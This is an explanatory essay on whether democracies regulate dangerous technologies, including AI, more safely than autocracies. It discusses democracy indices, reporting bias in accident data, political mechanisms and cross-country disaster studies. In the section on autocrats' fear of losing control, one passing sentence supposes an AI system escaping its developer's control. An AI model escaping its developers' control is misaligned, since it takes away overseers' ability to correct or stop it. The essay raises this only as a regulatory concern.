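# Does regime type predict how states regulate dangerous technology?

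## What does it mean to say that democracies regulate dangerous technology more safely?

Governments regulate dangerous technologies, such as nuclear reactors, laboratories that handle pathogens, chemical plants and now artificial intelligence, by licensing and inspecting them and punishing operators who break the rules. Some governments do this better than others, and one common explanation is regime type, meaning how a country's rulers gain, keep and lose power. In a democracy, voters can remove rulers in free elections, and courts, a legislature and a free press check those rulers in the meantime. Autocracies have no free elections that can remove their rulers. The assumption is that democracies handle dangerous technology more safely than autocracies.

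Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026 by the American developer of the Claude models, relies on this assumption. It argues that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape its rules, that those rules will help determine whether the technology is safe, and that democratically elected governments should therefore have that responsibility. Much of the paper concerns repression and military power, which are separate from accident risk, the chance of unintended harm. A country could do well on one and badly on the other.

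The claim is too vague to test without a measure of democracy and a definition of "more safely."

### Measuring regime type

The most detailed measure comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. More than 4,200 scholars and country experts supply its ratings, which cover over 600 attributes of political life. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part covers free and fair elections, universal suffrage, and the freedoms of speech, media and association that make elections meaningful. The liberal part covers the rule of law, equal civil liberties, and the checks that a legislature and courts place on the executive.

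A companion scheme sorts countries into four classes. Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive. Electoral autocracies hold them, but without enough freedom or fairness. Electoral democracies hold free and fair ones, and liberal democracies add effective courts, legislatures and civil liberties. These are the scores for 2025:

| Country | Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 | Class |
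|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.88 | Liberal democracy |
| Sweden | 0.85 | Liberal democracy |
| France | 0.80 | Liberal democracy |
| Germany | 0.78 | Liberal democracy |
| Poland | 0.64 | Electoral democracy |
| Slovakia | 0.57 | Electoral democracy |
| United States | 0.57 | Electoral democracy |
| Hungary | 0.32 | Electoral autocracy |
| China | 0.04 | Closed autocracy |

The European Union includes more than one regime type. Its members range from the top of the world democracy ranking to a country that V-Dem no longer classifies as a democracy, yet an EU regulation binds all of them in the same words. This makes the Union awkward to treat as a single "democratic" case, but useful for studying whether enforcement varies when the written law is the same.

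Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, in a commentary printed with the report, call the cut-off points between the classes arbitrary. Two countries in the same class may differ a good deal, while two on either side of a cut-off may hardly differ. A study that uses the continuous score therefore has a stronger basis for its conclusions than one that compares "democracies" with "autocracies" as groups.

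Much of the older statistical literature uses a different scale, Polity, which runs from −10 (a hereditary monarchy) to +10 (a consolidated democracy), according to the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project*. Scores of +6 and above count as democracy, scores of −6 and below as autocracy, and scores in between as "anocracy", a mixed regime. The score combines six measures of how a country chooses its executive, what constrains that executive and how openly groups compete for power. It leaves out how many people have the right to vote, so Polity is reasonable for testing whether constraints on rulers matter but poor for testing the effect of mass voting. China scored −7 in the last full edition, which ends in 2018. American government funding and regular updates both stopped in 2020, and the series in Our World in Data's *Democracy Index* goes no further than that year.

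### The American score has changed

The V-Dem score of the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries in 2025. Nord and colleagues therefore moved it from liberal to electoral democracy, but noted that the uncertainty in the data would also allow the higher class. Most of the decline came from a loss of media freedom and from Congress's failure to hold the president to account. The index of legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while judicial constraints slipped only from 0.90 to 0.84. The indicators for the quality of elections did not change, partly because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years, so the 2025 score still uses the ratings from the 2024 election.

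Polity rates the United States more harshly than V-Dem does. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces Polity, scored the country at +5 in 2020, +8 in 2021 and 0 from 20 January 2025, and states that the country "is no longer considered a democracy". It grades the presidency "Unlimited Executive Authority", which is hard to reconcile with V-Dem's score of 0.84 for judicial constraints. The V-Dem figure deserves more weight because V-Dem's experts rated the whole year, whereas the Polity grade dates from the day of the inauguration.

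Two other indices, which the Pew Research Center lists beside V-Dem's in *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*, show a much gentler decline. Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100, lowered the United States from 84 to 81 between 2024 and 2025 but still classes it as free. The Economist Intelligence Unit lowered it from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10, the lowest American score since the index began in 2006, and calls it a "flawed democracy". As a share of each scale, the one-year loss is 18% on V-Dem, 3% on Freedom House and 2% on the Economist index, while Polity's eight-point drop is 40% of its range.

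This matters less for a study of accidents than it might seem, if the study matches each accident to the country's score for that year. V-Dem's score for the United States in 2025 is the same as in 1965. An accident from the mid-1960s would be matched with a score near 0.57, and one from 2010 with a score of 0.85. Classifying the whole American record as "democracy" loses that difference. For AI, nearly all the relevant rules and incidents are recent, so the choice of index could decide which side of the comparison the United States falls on.

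### Four meanings of "safer"

The claim that democracies regulate dangerous technology more safely could mean that their rules are stricter, that they enforce them more firmly, that they have fewer or smaller accidents, or that they disclose accidents faster. It is easy to cite evidence for one of these and draw a conclusion about another. Anthropic, for example, supports its view of Chinese safety practice partly by noting that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. This count measures disclosure. It doesn't show how often anything went wrong, or even how much testing was done, since a laboratory that publishes nothing may have run many tests and kept the results private.

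Strict rules are the easiest of the four to compare, because governments publish their laws. A researcher can list the exposure limits, the penalties and what developers must do before releasing a product, such as testing or registration. But a strict law changes little if nobody inspects. Legislatures also often tighten the law after a disaster, so a comparison of many countries at a single point in time could show strict rules alongside frequent accidents even where the rules were working.

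Enforcement records, such as inspections, fines, prosecutions and withdrawn licences, are ambiguous. Fifty fines in a year may mean that the regulator is vigilant or that the industry is reckless. No fines may mean that every firm complied, or it may mean regulatory capture, where the regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how often firms broke the rules, which usually nobody has measured.

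Most people ultimately care about accidents, but even here, the country with fewer accidents may not be the one with smaller accidents. One country may have frequent minor leaks and no catastrophe, while another has no accidents for thirty years and then one that kills thousands. If a few very large accidents do most of the harm, a ranking by deaths can depend on a single accident.

Disclosure is valuable in itself, since people nearby can protect themselves and other operators can correct the same fault. It also interferes with the other three. A regulator that fines a plant for every fault it reports gives the plant a reason to stop reporting, so stricter enforcement can weaken disclosure. And a country that improves its reporting will appear to have more accidents the following year, even if its plants are no less safe.

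### Three obstacles to a test

Even if researchers settled on one meaning, such as fewer accidents, and found that democracies do better, they would still have to rule out confounders. These are factors that are correlated with regime type and could produce the difference by themselves.

Wealth is the obvious confounder. The four highest scorers on V-Dem's index are Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Switzerland, all of them rich, and rich countries can afford newer equipment and better-trained staff whether or not they are democracies. State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions through trained officials, money and reach, is related to wealth but distinct from it. The age of the industry also matters, because a country that adopts a technology early runs the experimental designs and makes the first mistakes, while a latecomer can buy equipment already improved in response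 to other people's accidents. If the early adopters were mostly democracies, this would make democracies look less safe in the raw figures, whereas wealth and capacity would usually make them look safer.

The standard remedy is to compare countries that are alike in these respects. This is easier because wealth and democracy do not always go together. Nord and colleagues give Singapore, a rich state with a very capable administration, a democracy score of 0.36, and Malawi, one of the world's poorest countries, 0.46. But such countries seldom run the technologies in question, and neither of these two has a nuclear power station. Holding wealth and competence fixed can also remove part of the effect being studied, if democracy itself makes countries richer or their officials more competent. The adjusted figure shows whether democracies are safer than equally rich and equally capable autocracies,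 which is a narrower question than whether democracies are safer.

Exposure is the amount of risky activity against which one counts accidents. A country with a hundred reactors will probably have more reactor accidents than a country with two, even if it is just as careful. Analysts usually adjust for this by dividing the number of accidents by reactor-years or laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year is one laboratory-year). But the risk in each of these units can vary. A year of operating an old reactor near the end of its licence carries a different risk from a year of operating a new one, as does a year in a laboratory that keeps dangerous viruses compared with one that tests drinking water. Choosing a unit is even harder for AI, since one could divide by models released, users or hours of unsupervised operation, and each would rank countries differently.

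Reporting bias arises because some states disclose more of their accidents than others. It is the most troublesome of the three obstacles here because a free press is part of the definition of democracy, while wealth only tends to accompany it. V-Dem's index includes media freedom and freedom of expression, so a country with a high score is, almost by definition, one where journalists can report accidents.

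### A worked example

Two hypothetical countries, Aland and Borland, each have ten reactor accidents and 100 reactor-years of operation in a decade. They are equally dangerous, but Aland discloses nine of its accidents and Borland discloses four. A researcher who has only the public record would conclude that Aland is more than twice as dangerous, although the countries differ only in how many accidents they disclose.

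Unequal disclosure can also make the country with more accidents look safer. If Borland has twenty accidents, twice as many as Aland, and still discloses 40% of them, the public count is eight for Borland and nine for Aland. At that disclosure rate, Borland could have up to 22 accidents and its expected count would still be lower than Aland's.

In the table, each country again has ten accidents, but their exposure differs. Rates are accidents per 100 reactor-years, with Aland's figure first in each pair.

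| Reactor-years | True rates | Recorded rates | What is true | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 10 and 10 | 9 and 4 | Equal danger | Aland 2.25 times as dangerous |
| 225 and 100 | 4.4 and 10 | 4 and 4 | Borland 2.25 times as dangerous | Equal danger |
| 500 and 100 | 2 and 10 | 1.8 and 4 | Borland 5 times as dangerous | Borland 2.2 times as dangerous |
| 100 and 500 | 10 and 2 | 9 and 0.8 | Aland 5 times as dangerous | Aland 11 times as dangerous |

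The raw count is nine against four in every row. Dividing by exposure helps a good deal, and in the third row it turns a wrong answer into a roughly right one, but it doesn't correct for the missing reports. If a country has N accidents, discloses a share p of them and has exposure E, its recorded rate is p × N / E. The ratio between two countries' recorded rates is then the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their disclosure shares. Here the ratio of disclosure shares is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, so Borland's accident rate relative to the other country's appears to be about 0.44 times its true value in every row.

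Nobody knows p for a real country, since that would require a list of the accidents it concealed. A researcher can still calculate how unequal disclosure would have to be to overturn a result. If Aland and Borland have equal exposure and record nine and four accidents respectively, Borland actually had more only if the share it discloses is less than four-ninths of Aland's. Whether that is believable depends on the technology. An explosion that neighbours can hear or fallout that crosses a border is hard to hide, while a laboratory worker's needle-stick is easy to hide. Restricting the comparison to large accidents therefore reduces the bias, but it leaves very few cases, so chance can strongly affect the result. Even if the two countries were equally dangerous and disclosed everything, thirteen accidents would split nine to four or more unevenly about 27% of the time.

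If democracies disclose a larger share of their accidents, recorded counts are biased against them. A finding that they have fewer recorded accidents is then stronger evidence of safety than it appears, provided the comparison accounts for confounders and exposure. A finding that they have more is weak evidence that they are more dangerous, because greater openness alone could produce it.

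## Why would a country's regime type affect how it handles technological risk?

Regime type could affect safety by changing how much rulers lose when people are harmed, what they know about the danger, or how quickly they can act. Some of these differences favour democracies and others favour autocracies, and several matter only for certain kinds of accident.

### Elections and a free press

The best-known argument for a democratic advantage concerns famine. Amartya Sen's *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) argues that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. When food runs short, newspapers report the hunger and opposition parties blame the government. Ministers who must face an election then have a strong reason to act, and the remedy is fairly simple, since public employment gives the poorest people an income to buy food. Without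 a free press or elections, a government can leave a disastrous policy in place, as China's did for three years during the famine of 1958–61, in which nearly 30 million people died.

Sen adds that India's famines stopped at independence and that the last was in 1943. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, disputes this, citing the 1966–67 famine in the Indian state of Bihar. Sen's rule may therefore depend on what counts as a "substantial" famine. The weaker claim that democracies correct such policies sooner would be consistent with a few exceptions.

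Even the weaker version may not extend to technology. Famine develops over months, in public, and a government can still stop it after the first reports. Air pollution and repeated factory fires are similar in this respect. But a reactor meltdown takes hours, and the decisions that could have prevented it may have been made decades earlier.

Rare catastrophes also give voters little to judge by. Suppose a neglectful government leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, while a careful one reduces it to 1 in 10,000. Over a four-year term, the neglectful government has a 99.6% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the careful one 99.96%. Voters who judge by results cannot tell them apart. Even over fifty years, the chances of avoiding one are 95% and 99.5%. If a catastrophe does happen, voters may punish the government in office for a predecessor's neglect.

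Experts have a milder version of the same problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that most people who work with reactors or similar systems will never experience a severe failure. They can learn from minor failures, which are much more common, but only if operators report them.

### Do voters reward prevention?

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this in the United States. It combined county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in the three years before each vote. It compares each county with itself over time and removes national swings, so lasting differences between counties, such as Florida's exposure to hurricanes, cannot explain the results.

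Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county. On average, the party gained one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. The standard error of the $7 estimate implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13, and even the bottom of that range exceeds the cost. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

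Disaster relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it was collective, such as clearing debris. This suggests that safety regulation may not win votes either, because its benefits are also collective.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. In its survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% would put relief first. Support for prevention remained higher after respondents considered arguments for both sides. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed about as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters hear less about prevention because relief follows a newsworthy event.

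The two results are compatible, since one concerns opinions and the other votes. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage, so they could not test the information explanation properly. If that explanation is right, a free press does less for prevention than Sen's argument implies, because journalists cover disasters but not the measures that prevent them.

Neither study includes an autocracy. If voters ignore prevention, democratic politicians lose one reason to invest in it, but autocrats may never have had that reason. The finding weakens the case for a democratic advantage but doesn't show that autocracies do better.

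### The size of the group a ruler must satisfy

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*, explains policy by the number of people a ruler needs to keep happy. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Both are large in a democracy, while a military junta may depend on a few senior officers.

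Rulers can reward supporters with private goods, such as money and contracts, or public goods, such as clean air, which benefit everyone. A ruler with $1 billion to spend could give $1 million each to 1,000 essential supporters, but only $100 each to 10 million. If spending the same sum on plant inspections would be worth $300 to every resident, the ruler would please 10 million supporters more with inspections, but 1,000 supporters far more with cash.

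A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate is also more loyal. Its members know that a new ruler could easily replace them, so they have reason to keep supporting the current one even when policy fails.

Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, apply the theory to floods, storms and earthquakes. They predict that large-coalition leaders are more likely to lose office when more people die, because deaths suggest incompetence, but that the occurrence of a disaster should matter little in itself. They expect small-coalition leaders to be threatened more by the occurrence of a disaster than by the number of deaths, because deaths outside the coalition do little to weaken the ruler, while a disaster can gather angry survivors in one place and make protest easier. Their analysis of disasters and leaders' time in office supported both predictions.

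An autocrat therefore has a reason to prevent some disasters, depending on where they happen. Quiroz Flores and Smith contrast the Chinese government's large relief effort after the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, a politically and economically important province, with its half-hearted response to the 2010 earthquake in remote Qinghai. Applied to technology, the theory predicts that autocracies will be more careful with a chemical plant near the capital than with one in a distant province.

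The evidence for coalition size itself is weaker. Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, re-ran the main regressions in the 2003 book. The book's method was meant to separate coalition size from democracy, but it attributed all the variation the two share to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy in the usual way, most of the important findings disappeared. For government spending, the coefficient on coalition size went from +2.32 to −4.47, so larger coalitions were associated with lower spending.

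This criticism is more about why democracies differ from autocracies than whether they do. Quiroz Flores and Smith got similar results when they replaced coalition size with the Polity democracy score, so their findings on disasters may reflect some other feature of democracy. Selectorate theory is also in tension with the American voting data, because it expects leaders who need millions of votes to win them with public goods, whereas Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded private payments.

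### Why autocrats disclose less

Protesting against an autocrat is dangerous unless many others join in, so people need to know that their neighbours are dissatisfied too. Published figures on a failing economy give everyone the same information and let everyone know that others have it. An autocrat who fears protest therefore has a reason to withhold such figures. In a democracy, the same figures help voters remove a bad government at the next election, so they have less reason to protest.

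*Measuring Transparency, Again* (Hollyer, Ge and colleagues, 2024) measures disclosure by whether governments report 228 economic and social statistics to the World Bank. Its index covers 149 countries from 1980 to 2015. Work with an earlier version found that more transparent autocracies were more likely to fall to mass protest or democratise, while more transparent democracies were more likely to survive. These results overwhelmingly hold with the new index. The index's creators also found that states with little capacity disclose at similar rates whatever their regime, and that the gap between democracies and autocracies appears among capable states.

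Some autocrats have reasons to disclose information. Transparent autocracies suffer fewer coups, so a ruler who fears a coup more than a popular uprising may gain from openness. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith) models rulers who can either suppress information or buy off potential rebels with more public goods. Their choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue.

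An index of economic statistics is only indirect evidence of whether governments disclose accidents, because a government might publish its inflation rate and hide a laboratory leak. Still, if autocrats conceal information because it helps people protest, they have an obvious reason to conceal a deadly accident that officials could have prevented.

### Courts and liability

Independent courts let victims punish a company without waiting for an election. An injured person sues, a judge whom the government cannot dismiss orders compensation, and other companies take more care to avoid similar payouts. Lawsuits can also make internal documents public, although the fear of being sued discourages companies from admitting faults voluntarily. Autocracies have courts too, so the difference between regimes should be largest when the defendant is the state or has powerful friends.

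Liability works poorly for catastrophes because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention unless the law also requires insurance or specific precautions.

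Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI will escape legal control in democracies and autocracies alike, because courts judge the acts of legal persons and an AI system is not one. This conclusion seems too strong, because the companies that build and deploy these systems are legal persons, and courts already hold owners liable for harm that their animals or machines cause. Proving which company's decision led to the harm may be the harder problem.

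### Lobbying and veto points

The benefits of a new technology are usually immediate and go to identifiable companies, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across the public. Companies therefore have more reason to organise than potential victims. In a democracy they can fund campaigns, lobby legislators and challenge rules in court. They may also capture the regulator, as happened with nuclear power in Japan. Companies can influence regulation in autocracies too, and those whose owners belong to the ruling coalition may not need to lobby.

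*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues, fairly optimistically, that advocates of regulation often lose the first contest or two but tend to win as the harm grows and the technology for controlling it improves. For example, governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before making manufacturers clean them up. This delay is tolerable when the damage is gradual, but not when a single accident could cause irreversible harm before the advocates win.

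Democracies also tend to have more veto points, meaning bodies such as a second legislative chamber or a constitutional court that can block a decision. Each one gives opponents of a safety law another chance to stop it, which favours developers when a technology is legal until a new law restricts it. But veto points also make existing laws harder to repeal, so if a technology is already illegal without a licence, they help keep the licensing rule in place. Democracies should therefore be slower both to regulate a new technology and to abandon the rules they already have.

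### Speed and fear in autocracies

An autocrat can order a company to stop work today, without a vote in the legislature or much risk that a judge will reverse the order. This speed is valuable when officials have noticed a fast-growing danger, but it adds to the risk when the government uses the same power to deploy a technology without review. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* gives the hypothetical example of a Chinese government that could decide on a Monday to add a new AI model to its surveillance system and have it running nationwide by Friday.

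Democratic executives can move quickly too. In January 2026, according to Enow, the Pentagon required the latest AI models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release. Veto points slow legislation much more than they slow decisions an executive can make alone.

Autocrats may also be cautious because a technology that spreads information outside official channels, or makes decisions that no official authorised, could threaten their hold on power. Fear of losing control should lead them to regulate such technologies strictly. Some of those rules would also reduce accident risk, since an AI system that escapes its developer's control also escapes the ruler's. Autocrats have much less reason to worry about products that harm people without threatening the regime. They may also regulate systems that the state uses for surveillance or war less strictly than products for the public.

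### Hidden accidents and short campaigns

These powers are of little use if the ruler doesn't know about the danger. Local officials in an autocracy depend on their superiors for promotion, so they may hide an accident they learn of. Their superiors have the same reason to hide it from the level above. Chinese officials have had this incentive to hide accident deaths. If officials at each of four levels pass on 80% of the bad news they receive, only about 41% reaches the ruler. Officials and companies in democracies hide bad news too, but journalists, opposition politicians and courts can expose it.

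When a disaster is too large to hide, an autocracy may respond with an enforcement campaign. The central government sends inspectors, closes plants and punishes local officials, and compliance improves quickly. Once the inspectors leave, officials return to the targets their careers normally depend on, such as economic growth, and companies become less careful. Enforcement figures from the year of a campaign would make the country look much stricter than it usually is. Democracies also tighten enforcement after disasters, but a permanent regulator with its own budget, and courts that let citizens challenge its inaction, should slow the decline.

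### The Collingridge dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge described a difficulty that every government faces. Early in a technology's development, a government could easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about the harms to decide what to restrict. By the time the harms are clear, companies and users depend on the technology and resist control.

The dilemma is less severe when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. For example, a factory using an unfamiliar process may still emit a well-understood pollutant. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds the problem more difficult when the mechanism of harm is also new, or when the technology is a broad and poorly defined capability, which is a fair description of general-purpose AI.

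Regime type could affect how early a state learns about a technology's risks and how it regulates the technology once the industry has grown powerful. Scientists and journalists in a democracy can publish warnings without permission, which may help the state learn of a danger sooner. An autocrat can more easily overrule a powerful private industry, but may not want to restrict one owned by the state or the ruler's supporters.

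### Predictions to test

The table shows which regime type each mechanism favours, for countries of similar wealth and state capacity. "Neither" means the mechanism removes an advantage democracies would otherwise have, and a dash means there is no clear prediction.

| Mechanism | Stricter rules | Firmer enforcement | Fewer or smaller accidents | Faster disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and a free press | Democracies, after visible harm | Democracies, after visible harm | Democracies, for frequent or gradual harm | Democracies |
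| Voters overlook prevention | Neither, before a disaster | Neither, before a disaster | Neither, for rare catastrophes | – |
| Large winning coalition | Democracies | Democracies | Democracies, especially outside major cities | – |
| Autocrats' fear of protest | – | – | Autocracies, only where unrest would threaten the ruler | Democracies, among capable states |
| Courts and liability | – | Democracies | Democracies, for harm that companies can afford to pay for | Mixed |
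| Lobbying and capture | Autocracies, if the industry is outside the ruling coalition | Autocracies, on the same condition | Autocracies, on the same condition | – |
| Veto points | Autocracies for new rules, democracies for keeping old ones | – | Depends on the existing rules | – |
| Power to halt a company | – | Autocracies | Autocracies, for dangers the ruler knows about | – |
| Ruler's fear of losing control | Autocracies, for technology that threatens the regime | Autocracies, for the same technology | Autocracies, for the same technology | – |
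| Subordinates hide bad news | – | Democracies | Democracies | Democracies |
| Campaign enforcement | – | Autocracies briefly, democracies over time | Democracies over time | – |

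## Do democracies have fewer technological disasters?

Cross-country statistics do not show that democracies have fewer technological disasters than autocracies. Only one of the main studies uses a measure close to democracy, and it found no clear difference. There is more evidence that corruption predicts these disasters, although that evidence is mixed. But democracies appear to lose fewer people to epidemics, and well-administered democracies seem to protect people better from natural disasters.

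### What counts as a disaster

Most of these studies use EM-DAT, the Emergency Events Database, which the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters runs at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium. It lists more than 22,000 disasters since 1900. An event qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions:

- ten or more people reported killed
- 100 or more people reported injured, homeless or otherwise in need of immediate help
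- a state of emergency
- a call for international assistance

The technological category covers industrial accidents (such as explosions, gas leaks and radiation releases), transport accidents (by air, road, rail and water), and miscellaneous fires and collapses. A bus crash that kills ten people and a reactor meltdown each count as one technological disaster.

All four conditions depend on disclosure. The centre compiles its list from UN agencies, charities, insurers, research institutes and press agencies, so an accident that none of them hears about is missing. If twelve workers die and the government admits to nine deaths, the event may be left off the list. Governments also decide whether to declare an emergency or ask for foreign help. Records from before 1988, when the centre took over the project and standardised its methods, are less reliable.

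### Corruption

*Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters* (Yamamura 2011) uses EM-DAT counts of technological disasters in 98 countries from 1984 to 2008. Countries averaged 1.7 disasters a year, but more than half of the annual counts were zero and the highest was 71. The main measure of corruption was a commercial risk rating from 0 to 6, with higher scores meaning less corruption. The less corrupt countries, those scoring above the midpoint, averaged 1.17 disasters a year, and the others averaged 2.58.

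Less corrupt countries are also richer, so Yamamura used a regression to control for GDP per person, population, government size, trade, and industry's share of the economy. A one-point improvement in the corruption score was associated with about 9% fewer disasters. With a World Bank index converted to the same scale, the figure was about 19%.

The proposed explanation is that corrupt officials sell licences to people who would fail the test, such as unqualified pilots. They also prefer new construction, which offers more opportunities for bribes, to maintenance, so existing infrastructure decays. Both could plausibly happen under any kind of regime.

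Causation could also run the other way, since a deadly accident may expose corruption and worsen a country's rating. Yamamura tried to solve this with instrumental variables, which are factors that predict corruption but should be linked to accidents only through it. Using French or British legal origins and the Catholic share of the population as instruments raised the estimate to between 56% and 92% fewer disasters per point, which is hard to believe. Legal tradition could easily affect accidents in other ways, such as through liability law, which would make it a poor instrument. The estimates of 9% and 19% are more credible.

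The study does not test regime type directly. Its main regressions include country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline, as Healy and Malhotra did by comparing each county with itself. This removes stable differences between countries, including differences in democracy. Sweden, for example, was a democracy throughout the period, so its baseline includes whatever effect democracy had on its accidents. Yamamura relies on the fixed effects to control for democracy, but they do so only where democracy did not change. Chile and South Korea both democratised during these years, so the corruption estimate may include some of the effect of such transitions.

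Fixed effects also reduce reporting bias. If a country always discloses 40% of its disasters, its baseline already reflects that rate. Bias remains if a country's disclosure changes. If a government became less corrupt and more open at the same time, EM-DAT would include a larger share of its disasters, which would hide some of the improvement and make Yamamura's estimate too small.

### The closest test of democracy

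In *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, Tselios and Tompkins analysed 224 countries from 1960 to 2016, using country fixed effects. Their outcome is whether a country had at least one disaster in a given year. At least one technological disaster occurred in 20% of country-years.

The study concluded that socioeconomic factors such as income, education and population density matter more than political ones. But for technological disasters, only population density was a consistent predictor. Education had no detectable effect, and the effect of income varied with the other variables in the model. The density result is also less informative than it looks. A country's land area hardly changes, so rising density within a country means a rising population. A 10% increase in density was associated with roughly 29% higher odds of a technological disaster that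 year. More people means more vehicles, factories and crowded buildings, so greater exposure probably explains the association.

Most of the political variables have little to do with regime type. They include whether the governing party is left-wing or right-wing and how much power regions have. The closest to a measure of democracy is the World Bank's "voice and accountability" score, which covers citizens' ability to choose their government and freedom of expression, association and the media. It runs from about −2.5 to 2.5 and was available only from 1996.

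A one-point higher score was associated with nearly double the odds of having at least one disaster of any kind in a year. For technological disasters alone, the estimated increase in the odds was 51%, but it was not statistically significant.

Tselios and Tompkins call the overall result surprising and suggest that poor governance data may be responsible. Reporting bias is at least as likely an explanation. The score includes media freedom, and EM-DAT relies partly on press reports, so a freer press alone could raise the number of recorded disasters. Fixed effects do not remove this bias, because the disclosure rate changes along with the score. Greater freedom could even have reduced the true number of technological disasters without the data showing it.

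Tselios and Tompkins' results on corruption conflict with Yamamura's. They found that better control of corruption went with more disasters overall and had no significant effect on technological ones. Yamamura counted each country's disasters per year, while Tselios and Tompkins recorded only whether a country had any, so a fall from twenty disasters a year to ten would show up only in Yamamura's data. Tselios and Tompkins' method also drops any country that had a disaster every year or never had one. This probably excludes China and India, which both averaged more than ten technological disasters a year in Yamamura's data. Yamamura's count makes better use of the information, so that finding deserves somewhat more weight, but the effect of corruption is not settled.

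### Market policy and industrial accidents

Economic policy may matter too. Blanton and Peksen (2018), in *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters*, studied 127 countries from 1981 to 2011 and found that major industrial disasters were more common where regulation was friendlier to business and the economy was more open to trade and foreign capital. Their earlier study, *Dying for Globalization?* (2017), covered 137 countries from 1971 to 2012 and found that policies to encourage globalisation, such as removing trade barriers, were more strongly associated with industrial accidents than trade and investment themselves.

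Both results are relevant to regime type, though neither is directly about it. Democracies and autocracies can both adopt business-friendly rules, but if democracies tend to have more open economies, they could have more industrial accidents for that reason. A study that ignored economic policy would then wrongly attribute those accidents to democracy. The finding on regulation also suggests that the content of the rules can matter under either kind of government.

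The evidence on trade is mixed. In Yamamura's regression with country and year effects, countries had fewer technological disasters when they traded more. Yamamura counted transport accidents as well as industrial ones, which may explain why the findings differ.

### Natural disasters

Research on natural disasters tests the effect of democracy more directly, but it mostly shows how well governments protect people from hazards they cannot prevent, such as earthquakes. That protection includes building codes, warning systems and emergency services. With technology, governments can also prevent the hazard itself.

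The economist Matthew Kahn's 2005 study of deaths from natural disasters is the usual starting point. According to *Gimme Shelter* (Ahlbom and Povitkina, 2016), Kahn found significantly higher death tolls in less democratic countries, and lower ones where governments were more effective, upheld the rule of law and controlled corruption. He found no sign that richer countries had fewer natural disasters. A country's wealth or quality of government may therefore reduce the harm from disasters more than their number.

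Ahlbom and Povitkina asked whether democracy helps only when officials are competent. Their outcome measure was the average number of people affected per natural disaster, based on EM-DAT figures for 125 countries. They scored democracy and quality of government from 0 to 10. The quality of government score combined corruption, law and order, and bureaucratic competence.

Without controls, each extra point of democracy was associated with about 36% fewer people affected. (The paper gives 56.5%, but this appears to be an error in converting the coefficient from a logarithmic scale.) Controlling for quality of government, income, population and disaster frequency reduced the figure to about 13%, which was only marginally significant. Income had a much clearer effect, with each doubling of GDP per person associated with about 39% fewer people affected.

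The effect of democracy also depended on the quality of government. At a quality score of 3, roughly that of Bangladesh, an extra point of democracy was associated with about 17% more people affected. At a score of 6, roughly that of Poland, it was associated with about 15% fewer. The effect changed direction at a quality score of around 4.4.

This supports the idea that voters can demand protection but need a competent administration to provide it. There are three reasons for caution:

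- The pattern appears only when comparing different countries. Countries that became more democratic over time showed no detectable improvement, which Ahlbom and Povitkina attribute to the slow pace of political change.
- Their democracy index includes equal access to health care and the share of the budget spent on public goods. It therefore partly measures the kind of provision it is supposed to explain.
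- V-Dem had no data at the time for Singapore, Qatar, Bahrain or Kuwait. The main analysis therefore leaves out several of the rich, capable autocracies that would make the best comparison.

Unequal disclosure of victims could also explain why democracy appears to do harm in badly governed countries.

### Epidemics

The largest estimate in favour of democracy comes from *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths* (McMann and Tisch, 2021), whose main result is that a fully democratic country would have about 70% fewer deaths per epidemic than a fully autocratic one. The study uses EM-DAT's records of epidemics from 1900 to 2019, excluding COVID-19, and V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index. The size of the difference depends on which variables the model controls for.

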